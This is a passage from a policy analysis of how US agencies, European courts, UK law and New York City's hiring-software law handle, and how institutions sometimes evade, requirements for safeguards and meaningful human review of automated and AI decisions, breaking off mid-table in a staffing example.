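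Brookings did a better test by matching more than 1,000 uses across the two years by agency and name. Agencies were mostly consistent. Of the uses that had needed safeguards in 2024, 175, or about 85 per cent, kept an equivalent label. Agencies downgraded 32, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, and moved eight others up into the category that needs safeguards. They justified more than half of the downgrades by saying that the output was not the principal basis for a decision.

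An AI use can be labelled high-impact and still lack the safeguards. Brookings found that more than 85 per cent of the high-impact uses in operation were missing some of the required information about their safeguards. Agencies may have done the work without reporting it, but outsiders cannot check.

The lists are also incomplete, so any count of reclassified systems misses the uses that agencies never list. In August 2026 the FBI's top AI official said that the bureau had 139 approved uses, more than double the number in its public inventory, FedScoop reported. GAO had told 15 agencies to update their inventories after an earlier review.

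### The refugee office's tools

The health department (HHS) classed two of the nearly 450 AI uses on its 2025 list as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’*. The share was 23 per cent at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), 36 per cent at the Justice Department and 59 per cent at the Department of Veterans Affairs. In 2024, HHS had reported only four uses that needed safeguards. None kept that status in 2025, although one may no longer be on the list.

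One of the four belongs to the Office of Refugee Resettlement, which cares for migrant children who have no parent or guardian with them. When border officers separate a child from a parent, a legal settlement requires them to send the office certain details about the parent. These arrive as free text, sometimes incomplete, and the office used to track them "manually and inconsistently". A system from the software company Palantir now extracts the details and checks whether any are missing.

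In 2024 HHS classed this system as safety-impacting. In 2025 HHS presumed the system was high-impact but then decided it was not, explaining that it was "narrowly focused on extracting key data points from scanned notices". This is a clear example of reclassification, since the definition used a "principal basis" test in both years and the system seems to have served the same purpose.

HHS has a reasonable argument that copying a parent's details into a database decides nothing, and the system may well be more reliable than the old manual tracking. But if the system copies a detail wrongly and staff rely on it, they may look for the wrong parent. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, called the margin of error for such uses "extremely low". Whether HHS classified the system correctly depends on whether staff check the extracted details against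 the original notice. HHS has not published that information and did not answer FedScoop's questions.

A second tool at the same office shows why reclassification is hard to prove from an inventory. The office receives hundreds of reports a day about the safety of children it has released. In 2024 it listed a tool that would read these reports and recommend which ones staff should handle first. The 2025 list has a very similar tool under a new title, with no mention of priorities, and HHS gave it the lower classification on the same ground as the Palantir system. The public entry does not show whether the office removed the ranking function, which could justify the lower classification, or only rewrote the description, which would mean the children lost a safeguard.

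HHS did not even presume that two other tools were high-impact. One of them, not yet in use, would read essays from applicants for health care scholarships and "do the first cut at scoring".

### Surveillance towers and ELITE

DHS used the exception much more. Its January 2026 inventory listed 51 active high-impact uses and 46 that it had presumed were high-impact but then decided were not, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security*. DHS usually reasoned that the technology only supported a decision. It still classified 35 of its law enforcement uses as high-impact, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026).

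One excluded system runs on surveillance towers along the border. It uses cameras to detect people, vehicles and animals, and alerts border agents when it classifies something as a person. DHS argues that the AI "merely alerts to the presence of an item it was trained to detect". Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, replies that agents cannot watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where armed officers go. She works for Democracy Forward, a legal group that opposes many of the administration's policies.

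The disagreement is about which decision to examine. An agent who arrives still decides whether to stop or arrest anyone, and the alert may play little part in that decision. But the decision to send the agent depends heavily on the alert, and Froude argues that even an encounter with agents can significantly affect a migrant's rights, which would make the tower high-impact. If only the decision to stop or arrest someone counts, DHS has a reasonable case, but then almost any system that finds people for officers to question would escape the safeguards.

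The other prominent exclusion is ELITE, a Palantir tool that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses to find people it wants to deport. DHS ruled it out because its outputs "are limited to normalized address data", meaning addresses in a standard format. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) contrasts this with internal ICE materials obtained by the news site 404 Media. According to those materials, ELITE can fill a map with potential targets, compile a dossier on each person and give a confidence score for their current address. Later reporting and sworn testimony from officers indicate that ICE has also used it to find "target rich" areas.

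The two descriptions may both be accurate. OMB's requirements apply only to the functions of a system that rely on AI, so DHS could argue that ordinary software draws the map and AI only cleans up the addresses. DHS has not published enough about ELITE to confirm this. Its inventory also lists generative AI that extracts information from criminal records and warrants. The addresses themselves can matter a great deal if officers use them to decide which homes to visit.

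It is unclear whether anyone can challenge DHS's determination. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues suggest that older laws might help people whom ELITE targets. The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act, for example, requires an agency that matches certain government records to notify people and let them verify the information before acting against them. But the public record does not show that ELITE is a matching programme under that act.

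Even where DHS accepted the high-impact label, it used the technology before its safeguards were ready. Mobile Fortify, an app that compares faces and fingerprints with government records, went into use in May 2025. In January 2026, ICE had not finished its impact assessment or created a way for people to appeal. This did not yet breach the memo, because the deadline was more than two months away.

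### Changes around the deadline

Several agencies revised their inventories around 3 April 2026, adding details about safeguards and, in some cases, removing the high-impact label. DHS didn't publish its revision until July. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*, DHS had filled in most of the missing information about its high-impact systems but had also changed the status of several others.

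| System | Change in the July inventory | Explanation and safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity (border agency) | From high-impact to ruled out | No reason; DHS deleted completed safeguard entries |
| Consular Consolidated Database (immigration service) | From high-impact to ruled out | DHS called it an advanced search function for visa data |
| License Plate Capture and Analysis (ICE) | From operational to pilot | No reason; DHS deleted entries marked "in-progress" |
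| Answer Engine (airport security) | Up to high-impact | No reason; DHS added safeguard information |
| Hurricane Score (ICE) | Retired | ICE had used it since February 2019 |

The licence plate tool is the most doubtful case. ICE put it into operation in September 2025, so it had been running for about ten months when the inventory listed it as a pilot. A pilot is exempt from the minimum practices only if it is small and short, and agencies should still apply the practices where practicable. DHS did not explain why the tool qualified. ICE may have scaled it back, but a change of status alone would not give drivers more protection.

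Tom Bowman of CDT thought the traveller identity tool "may be the most troubling entry", because the border agency had described its safeguards and then erased the description. The agency may have kept the safeguards, but travellers can no longer tell, because OMB does not require it to publish them for a system outside the category.

DHS also moved Answer Engine, a screening tool, up into the high-impact category, which Bowman took as evidence that reclassification can work properly. However, DHS considered an appeal process inapplicable, even though Bowman thought the tool could leave someone unable to travel.

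ICE also retired Hurricane Score, which rated people from one to five on how likely they were to disappear while their immigration cases continued. DHS did not say whether the deadline was the reason, and Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that the tool had not helped ICE as intended. ICE retired a high-impact résumé screener as well, about six months after introducing it.

Reviewers disagree about how well DHS has met its reporting duties. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) reports that GAO found the required information in the January inventory. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, argue that DHS and ICE have not met even the administration's minimal transparency standards. Part of the disagreement may be over what counts as meeting those duties,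 since an agency can complete every field on a form and still tell the public very little about how a system performs.

### The personnel office's argument about human review

In August 2026 OPM, the government's personnel agency, gave the fullest defence so far of a narrow reading of "principal basis". Its *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026) advises agencies that several common uses of AI in hiring are generally not high-impact. The advice covers drafting job announcements, checking files before an offer and analysing past hiring. It also covers screening résumés, summarising applications and helping officials evaluate candidates, although OMB presumes that screening applicants is high-impact.

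OPM argues that an official who independently reviews the evidence, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result has supplied "the decision's own justification", so the tool's output informs the decision without being a principal basis for it. OPM does not argue that a human signature is enough to take a tool out of the category.

Suppose a job requires three years of accounting experience. An AI system finds the relevant lines in an applicant's résumé and reports that she has only two. Her rejection is based on the AI output if an official reads only that summary and clicks "reject", but on the résumé if the official reads the whole application and counts the years before rejecting her.

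The OPM memo is stricter than its critics sometimes suggest, even though OPM wants more AI in hiring. OPM calls its test for high-impact AI "functional, not formal". Officials must base their decisions on the underlying documents and be able to reach the same result without the AI. Nominal human review does not exempt a tool. An agency must treat it as high-impact if officials merely approve its output in practice, or if their written reasons just repeat the AI's.

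OPM also has a practical reason for the advice. In *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, Starr, OPM's chief information officer, explains that agencies were "overly cautious" and often assumed that any AI in hiring was high-impact. Starr says federal hiring takes 87 days on average, against a target of 80. Staff who try a new tool risk blame if it goes wrong, while other people get most of the benefit, so many do nothing and applicants wait longer.

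Anex-Ries thought the guidance was generally a positive step but objected to its treatment of tools that evaluate applicants. In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), he argues that a tool can strongly affect an outcome without an agency classing it as high-impact. A summary or recommendation about a candidate will probably heavily influence who gets the job, even if an official makes the final decision.

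Froude makes the more general argument that readers cannot disregard an AI output once they have seen it. The system has already selected which facts to include and how to present them, so an official who reads the summary before the file may look for whatever confirms it. This is plausible, but if any influence counts as "principal", the word excludes almost nothing, since a colleague's note or an ordinary keyword search also affects what an official notices.

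Sorelle Friedler told FedScoop that it would be easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That question is harder to evade, but it would cover many trivial tools. Agencies could still use those tools, since high-impact AI is allowed, but they would have to do extra testing and paperwork. But if Starr is right that the label deters agencies, a broader category would also delay useful tools.

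OPM's conditions also conflict with the goal of saving time. Suppose an official has 300 applications and needs six minutes to read each one properly, or 30 hours in total. If the official still reads every application in full, AI saves only the time spent searching for the relevant lines. If the official instead spends one minute on each summary, the work takes five hours, but the review no longer meets OPM's conditions. The more time AI saves, the more closely somebody should check whether the review is still independent.

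An agency could test whether the AI output influences officials' decisions by giving a sample of applications to officials who have not seen the output and comparing their decisions with those of officials who have. OPM asks for sampling to check that the AI is accurate, but not for this comparison. It leaves the classification to each agency and supplies model wording for the form. European law has prompted similar arguments about when human involvement is meaningful, and courts there have had to settle some of them.

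### Homeland Security's power to waive its own rules

DHS also revised its internal AI directive, effective September 2026, replacing a version from January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026) reports that the two versions are mostly alike, but the new one lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including the bans on certain uses.

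One of those bans bars DHS from using AI for improper large-scale monitoring or tracking of people, or for predicting their emotions or future behaviour. DHS kept it almost unchanged. In the same month, ICE awarded a $125 million contract for services that would let it monitor a million people and identify possible crime and fraud before they happen. An ICE spokesperson said the agency would check whether any AI in the contract complied with the directive.

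Bowman objects that the chief AI officer can lift a ban indefinitely, without an independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices and without telling Congress or the public. OMB's waivers are more tightly controlled, since an agency must renew them every year and publish a summary. A waiver under the DHS directive must still be consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy, so the officer cannot use it to escape M-25-21. Emergencies may also justify some exceptions. But when a ban goes further than existing law, its protection depends on the chief AI officer keeping it in force.

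A smaller edit to the directive changed the chief privacy officer's duty from ensuring that AI "does not erode" privacy protections to ensuring only that it "complies" with them. The old wording resembled a small non-regression clause, while the new wording allows AI to reduce privacy as long as it stays within the rules in force at the time.

DHS made this change openly, so it is not evasion. But officials who want to defend existing privacy protections can no longer cite a duty to prevent their erosion.

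### Staff cuts and the human in the loop

Human oversight also requires enough people to do it. In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, who manages IT programmes and security at the Department of Agriculture, told a conference that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" after cuts to staff and contractors. "We just don't have the resources anymore," he said (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*).

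Rojas was talking about IT tools and agents, not decisions on farm subsidies or food benefits. He wanted agents to have minimal privileges and the department to monitor its networks continuously, which may be a sensible way to supervise routine technical work. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at the border agency, defended human review at the same event. Rojas's remark is therefore weak evidence that agencies have already abandoned review of decisions about people, though it is good evidence that budget cuts can lead an official to consider human review unaffordable.

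The refugee office has a similar problem with more serious stakes. In its inventory entry, the office partly attributes its backlog of child-safety reports to a staff shortage on the team that reviews them. If the AI tool organises the reports accurately, the team can reach children in danger sooner. But the same shortage leaves fewer people to notice when the tool misses something.

Agencies also need people who understand the technology. Brookings found that the government had posted only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise since the start of 2025, compared with 318 AI-related listings in 2024 alone. Many of the specialists hired under Biden were still on probation when the workforce cuts began, which made them easier to dismiss. Brookings could not tell how many left.

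Losing reviewers can weaken AI safeguards indirectly. In principle, an agency must switch off its high-impact systems if it cannot provide suitable oversight. But OMB set no minimum number of reviewers or maximum caseload, so an agency that has cut its staff still decides how much oversight is suitable.

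## Automated decision laws: adding a human to escape the rule

The US federal safeguards can apply to an AI system even if an official oversees every decision. Europe's main rule on automated decisions, by contrast, stops applying once a person plays a real part in the decision. A company or public body can therefore try to escape the European rule by adding a person to the process, even if that person contributes nothing useful.

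Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The two examples in the GDPR's preamble are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

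Article 22 of the GDPR sets an ordinary minimum standard for solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the result. It must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved".

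### The word "solely"

Suppose a bank's software rejects 200 loan applications a day and sends the letters automatically. Article 22 applies, so the bank must fit one of the exceptions and explain the logic to applicants who ask. If an employee clicks "confirm" before each letter goes out, the bank can argue that the decisions are no longer based solely on automated processing. The applicants get the same answer for the same reasons, but with less protection. The employee might spend no more than the 1.2 seconds per file reported at Cigna. According to Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a commentary from a barristers' chambers, the word "solely" has long been a concern.

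Without the threshold, the rule could cover a clerk who uses a spreadsheet. An organisation that adds a competent reviewer with time to disagree has given people much of what Article 22 is meant to secure. Adding a human is evasion only if the review is nominal, so courts need some way to distinguish nominal review from real review.

### Uber's deactivated drivers

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal faced this question in April 2023. Uber had told several drivers that it was deactivating their accounts because they had committed fraud, and it called the deactivations final. According to WageIndicator's summary of the ruling, *April 2023*, the drivers lost significant income, and nobody from Uber had spoken to them personally.

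The drivers argued that software had made the decisions to deactivate them without meaningful human intervention. Uber replied that its staff had reviewed the cases. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that the court found the deactivations were based solely on automated decision-making. Uber had not shown that its employees played more than a symbolic part in them.

This is a look-through rule, so a court applying it asks what the reviewer contributed. The organisation has to supply the evidence, because the GDPR requires organisations to demonstrate that they comply, whereas in the Guatemala case the accuser had to supply it.

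The ruling did not establish how much review is enough. A court can easily reject a review that leaves no evidence of thought. It would have more trouble judging a trained employee who spends five minutes on each file and agrees with the software 99 times out of 100, because the employee could be deferring to the software or the software could be right that often.

The drivers mainly wanted information about how Uber had used their data. The court held that Uber could not withhold relevant explanations of its algorithms as trade secrets. Uber did not fully comply, and in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

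### SCHUFA and the score that decides

Two companies can also split a decision, so that one company's software produces a score and a person at the other acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay loans and sells the results to banks and other businesses. A woman whom the courts called OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to erase some of it. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general description of its method, but said that the factors and their weights were trade secrets and that its customers made the actual decisions.

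The data protection regulator in the state of Hesse sided with SCHUFA. OQ went to an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (December 2023), the CJEU ruled that it could, if the lender "draws strongly" on the score.

The judges divided Article 22 into three conditions: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal or similarly significant effect. They read "decision" broadly enough to include a credit score. SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically, which met the condition on automation. It also had a significant effect, because the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low.

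The judges worried that a narrower reading would let companies circumvent the article. If the score were only a preparatory step, SCHUFA would not have to explain it. The bank might have to explain its refusal but usually could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The CJEU also called Article 22 a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the affected person never invokes it. SCHUFA's scoring was therefore unlawful unless it fitted one of the exceptions. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that German law authorised it, because the relevant provision covered the use of scores but not their calculation.

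The Amsterdam court examined what the human did, while the Court of Justice examined how heavily the score's recipient relied on it. The Court of Justice's test is harder to evade with a token reviewer, since adding a bank employee does not help if the bank still refuses nearly everyone with a low score. It resembles the "principal basis" test for US federal AI, except that a court applies it instead of the agency that owns the system.

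Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholars, points out that the result depends on a factual finding about how banks behave. Suppose 1,000 people have scores below a bank's threshold. If the bank refuses 980 of them, the score probably counts as the decision, but if it refuses 600, the answer is unclear because the judges set no percentage. A high refusal rate also doesn't prove that the score caused the refusals. A loan officer who never saw the score might have refused the same 980 people because of their debts.

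It is also unclear how far the ruling applies when one organisation both produces the score and makes the final decision, as a benefits office might. The judges tied their concern about circumvention to a case with three parties. That concern is weaker when an office runs its own software, because the office can explain the score, but the claimant has just as strong an interest in a real decision by a human.

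### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

Britain kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU and has since rewritten Article 22. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* in effect adopts the Amsterdam court's approach by defining a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The rule would therefore still apply if a bank employee clicked "confirm" without reading anything.

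The same act also loosened the rule. Since 5 February 2026, organisations have generally been free to automate significant decisions if they tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The government has called the result a "more permissive framework", according to Wiggin's *Automated Decision-Making*. The change was not evasion, because it openly revised an ordinary minimum.

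Allowing automated decisions with safeguards, instead of banning them, may even reduce evasion. Under a ban, a company that wants to automate has a strong reason to add a nominal reviewer. If it can automate lawfully, it saves much less by pretending that a person decided, though it can still avoid the four safeguards by claiming that a person was meaningfully involved.

The definition also depends on who can change or interpret it. The new Article 22D lets a minister, with Parliament's approval, make regulations on which cases count as having meaningful human involvement. A minister could use this power to rule out rubber-stamping, or to declare that a weak form of review is meaningful, which would be reclassification.

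For now, the details come from a draft of *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), which the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published on 31 March. Under the draft, reviewers should be trained to understand a system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. Designing the system does not count as human involvement, because designers work before there is any particular person to decide about. Otherwise, organisations could argue that every automated decision involves a human, since humans design every automated system.

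In a draft impact assessment from May, the ICO (2026) cited evidence that organisations apply the idea of meaningful human involvement inconsistently. In *AI and recruitment*, the law firm Edwin Coe expected final guidance later in 2026, followed by a statutory code of practice.

The British wording also does not settle the question in SCHUFA, which was whether calculating a credit score is itself a decision. If an agency's software calculates a score and a bank employee considers it carefully, the loan decision has meaningful human involvement but the score has none. British courts could decide that only the loan decision counts, because the Court of Justice ruled after Britain had left the EU and they need not follow its ruling.

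### The EU's Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed its own change to Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU technology law. The proposal kept the three exceptions but rewrote the article as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. Under the proposal, a company could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision.

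"Forbidden unless" and "allowed only if" are logically the same when the exceptions are the same, so the restatement alone might have changed little. The addition on contracts matters more. A regulator can currently argue that an automated loan decision is not "necessary" for a contract because the bank could have paid someone to read the application, and the proposal would have removed that argument.

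EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moved Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, which represents employees, also saw a retreat from the general ban. The SCHUFA ruling helps explain their concern, because it relied partly on reading the article as a prohibition.

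There is a reasonable case for reform in both Britain and the EU. The current test of necessity is vague, and companies may keep humans in routine decisions only because lawyers are nervous. Dechert's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment* reports that the ICO found automation brought significant benefits to the employers it had spoken to about recruitment. People can still ask for human intervention after a decision, and a careful review of a disputed case may be more useful than hurried approval of many routine ones.

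The weakness of this argument is that a right to contest a decision helps only those who use it, while a ban also protects someone who never learns why a bank refused them. Few Medicare Advantage patients appealed denials of nursing care, even though appeals nearly always succeeded. People refused a job interview would probably be even less likely to appeal, since many would apply elsewhere instead.

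In February 2026 the member states received the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a draft for their negotiations on the proposal. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the change to Article 22 appeared to have been dropped, and EDRi welcomed the removal in a later article, *The Digital Omnibus*. A Council of the EU document shows that member states commented that spring on a version with a recital describing the remaining amendments as "preserving the same level of data protection". A recital can guide a court's interpretation, but it would not stop legislators from lowering that level later.

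Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on the AI part of the package on 7 May 2026. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reports that the data protection part had fallen behind by June. The article favours reform but criticises the package for doing nothing about enforcement. It argues that regulators who have read the GDPR broadly would therefore read any new exemptions narrowly. Article 22 apparently still stood in its original form in late 2026.

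### New York City's hiring-software law

New York City tried a lower threshold in Local Law 144, which it began to enforce in July 2023. The law covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote, even if a human makes the final decision. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for racial and gender bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The law does not set a maximum level of bias, so it is an ordinary minimum standard for testing and disclosure.

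The law applies if a tool is used to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". In its rules, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) narrowed this phrase to cover only employers that rely on the tool's output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule a conclusion reached another way, including by a person.

The rule on weights makes the threshold easy to avoid. For example, three employers could buy the same software and combine its score with a résumé review and an interview.

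| Employer | Software score | Résumé review | Interview | Does the score have the most weight? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 25% | 25% | Yes, so the law applies |
| B | 34% | 33% | 33% | Yes, so the law applies |
| C | 33% | 33% | 34% | No |

Employer C is outside the law unless it uses the score to overrule its other findings. Its candidates face nearly the same process as Employer B's but have no right to an audit or a notice. Few employers write down exact weights, so in practice an employer can describe its process in whatever way keeps it outside the law. The law provides no formal way to challenge this self-classification.

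### What 391 employers published

Researchers from Cornell University, the research institute Data & Society and Consumer Reports tested the law a few months after it took effect. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and searched the websites and job pages of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 267 of the employers were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, and 14 of the 18 reports came from those employers.

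These figures do not show that the other 373 employers broke the law. An employer without a report may not use such software, or may have decided that its software falls outside the definition. It may have been waiting for an auditor, published its report somewhere the students did not look, been unaware of the law, or hidden a bad result. An outsider cannot tell which, so the researchers could count employers who complied but not those who failed to, a condition they call "null compliance".

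Consumer Reports emailed the employers to check the findings. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer said it used these tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs. That may be a benefit of the law or a loss of useful software, depending on how the tools compare with human recruiters. Another employer published an audit with a long disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool.

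The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent shops, warehouses or small firms. Gerchick et al. (2025) later collected all the public audits they could find by early November 2024, a total of 44. That is more than in 2023 but still very few for a city of New York's size.

The published audits also look suspiciously good. Auditors calculate an impact ratio by dividing one group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool passes 50 per cent of men and 35 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. US employment regulators traditionally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. But auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. They also said that some clients had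 paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

Employers have a financial reason not to publish an audit. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single violation, and a published audit could help someone bring a discrimination claim for more than that. An employer that publishes nothing takes little risk unless the city investigates.

The threshold can be defended because it rewards employers for giving software less weight, which may be what a city wants. *Null Compliance* nevertheless recommends defining the tools by their purpose, so that the law would cover any system that turns job seekers' data into a score or ranking, however an employer claims to use it. Employer C would then need an audit too, but the law would also cover tools with very little influence.

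### The comptroller's audit

DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find violations, and very few people complained. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's auditor, called this enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The audit covered the law's first two years. Operators at the city's 311 helpline misrouted 75 per cent of the auditors' test calls, so those calls never reached DCWP. One operator told a caller to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

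DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, involving, for example, the auditors' independence, the data and how companies published results. DCWP had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. This was only loosely a proxy change, because the law was new and enforcement had never been stronger. But it had the same effect as cutting inspectors, since nobody checked everything the law required.

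All 32 companies had published an audit, so the review did not cover employers that published nothing. An employer that published a flawed audit was more likely to be investigated than one that decided the law did not apply to it. The 17 findings are only potential breaches, and several could concern the same company.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The first point is weak, because an agency that misses complaints and seldom investigates will see little evidence of violations. The second is more persuasive, since a city agency has many laws to enforce. DCWP fully accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It promised to track complaints, consult the technology office and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. But it declined to study why so few people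 complain or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, and it would not commit to fully investigating the 17 possible breaches. Timko and Schmidt, who work for a firm that sells bias audits, still expect firmer enforcement.

Mayor Zohran Mamdani has since given DCWP more money and staff, and its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients that November, lists algorithmic decision-making, pricing and subscriptions among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. According to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, which covered a city council hearing in October, Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws.

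The council has also ordered a study of how these tools affect employees, under *Local Law No. 25* (2026). More inspectors could catch employers who publish bad audits or none at all. They would still have trouble with an employer that gives its software 33 per cent of the weight in a decision, because the city's rules may not require that employer to have an audit.

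## Which routes would defeat a floor on human authority over public AI

A human-authority floor would face the same routes that governments and companies have used against older rules.

| Case | Kind of floor | Route | Who decided whether the rule applied | How the change came to light | Reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US appliance standards | Non-regression clause | Reclassification | The Department of Energy, subject to the courts | Published rules | Dishwashers yes; showerheads yes, then undone |
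| US welfare spending | Non-regression clause, set below the old level | Proxy change | The federal health department | Federal audits and a congressional hearing | No |
| Civil servants and judges | Ordinary minimum | Reclassification | The US President; in Hungary and Poland, legislatures and then the EU's court | Published orders and laws | Poland yes, Hungary partly, United States no |
| British care homes | Ordinary minimum | Outsourcing | The courts | Lawsuits by residents and families | Mostly, through three acts of Parliament |
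| Guatemala's labour laws | Ordinary minimum | Proxy change | Arbitrators | A complaint by trade unions | No |
| Medicare | Ordinary minimum | Outsourcing and, allegedly, nominal human review | Insurers and contractors, under federal supervision | Journalists, a Senate inquiry and federal audits | No |
| US federal AI | Ordinary minimum | Reclassification | Each agency | The agencies' own inventories | Rarely |
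| Automated decision laws | Ordinary minimum | Reclassification, by adding a person | Companies at first, then courts in Europe | Lawsuits in Europe; researchers and a state audit in New York | In the European cases, not yet in New York |

When protection was restored, someone outside the accused body usually had the power to restore it. The EU's Court of Justice ordered Poland to reinstate its judges, a Dutch court ruled for Uber's drivers, and Parliament extended the Human Rights Act after care home residents lost in court. Changes have mostly lasted where the government that made them also kept control of the rule, as with welfare spending, the US civil service and federal AI.

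There are two exceptions. Guatemala faced independent arbitrators and still won, because the treaty's trade condition was very hard to prove. The Department of Energy withdrew the dishwasher classes itself after an election brought in new leaders.

Publishing changes made them easier to find but did not reverse them. The order on civil service posts and the regulation on counting charity were both public, and both are still in force. Changes in how people did the work were much harder to find. UnitedHealthcare's denial rates for nursing care became public only after Senate staff obtained company records.

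The table cannot show how often evasion succeeds. It includes only cases that somebody noticed, so it probably understates the less visible routes, especially proxy change. Only two of the eight cases involved a non-regression clause, which is too few to tell whether such clauses are harder to evade than an ordinary minimum.

### A sample clause

Suppose a legislature passed this non-regression clause:

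> No public authority shall refuse a person a benefit, restrict a person's liberty, or refuse or revoke a licence with less human control over the decision than applied to decisions of that kind on the day this Act came into force.

The clause forbids public authorities to make decisions with less human control than there was on the day the act took effect. It does not specify who judges compliance, so each agency would at first decide for itself whether it complied.

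It also leaves "human control" undefined. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three common models. A human "in the loop" approves each decision, a human "on the loop" monitors the system and handles exceptions, and a human "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall performance. Suppose officials approved every refusal when the act began, but now watch a dashboard while software sends the refusal letters. A court could probably see that human control had fallen, but the agency would reply that an official can still stop any refusal.

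Reclassification offers easier ways to avoid the floor. The agency could call a refusal a "suspension pending verification", which might last for months. It could describe its software as a tool that only tidies data, as Homeland Security did with ELITE. Or the government could close one benefit and open another under a new name. No "decisions of that kind" would have existed when the act took effect, so the new benefit would arguably have no baseline, just as the fast dishwashers had no standard.

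Outsourcing works because the clause binds only a "public authority". The EU's AI Act has broader wording. It classifies AI for judging eligibility for essential public benefits as high-risk when the system is meant for use "by public authorities or on behalf of public authorities", as quoted in *AllotNet* (2026), a paper on software for allocating humanitarian aid. That would cover a contractor. But the paper points out that a charity using such a tool on its own caseload falls squarely within this wording only when it acts on behalf of a public authority. A government could therefore replace a benefit with grants to charities that run their own schemes, and argue that the charities act for themselves.

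A proxy change does not need any argument about the clause's wording, because the agency can cut its staff.

### The staffing example

Suppose a benefits agency makes 1.2 million decisions a year, and an official spends six minutes reviewing each one when the act takes effect. The work takes 120,000 hours a year, so the agency needs 75 reviewers working 1,600 hours each. Budget cuts then remove 60 of them. The remaining 15 have 24,000 hours between them, or 1.2 minutes for each decision.

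| | Decisions a year | Reviewers | Decisions a person reviews | Minutes for each review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
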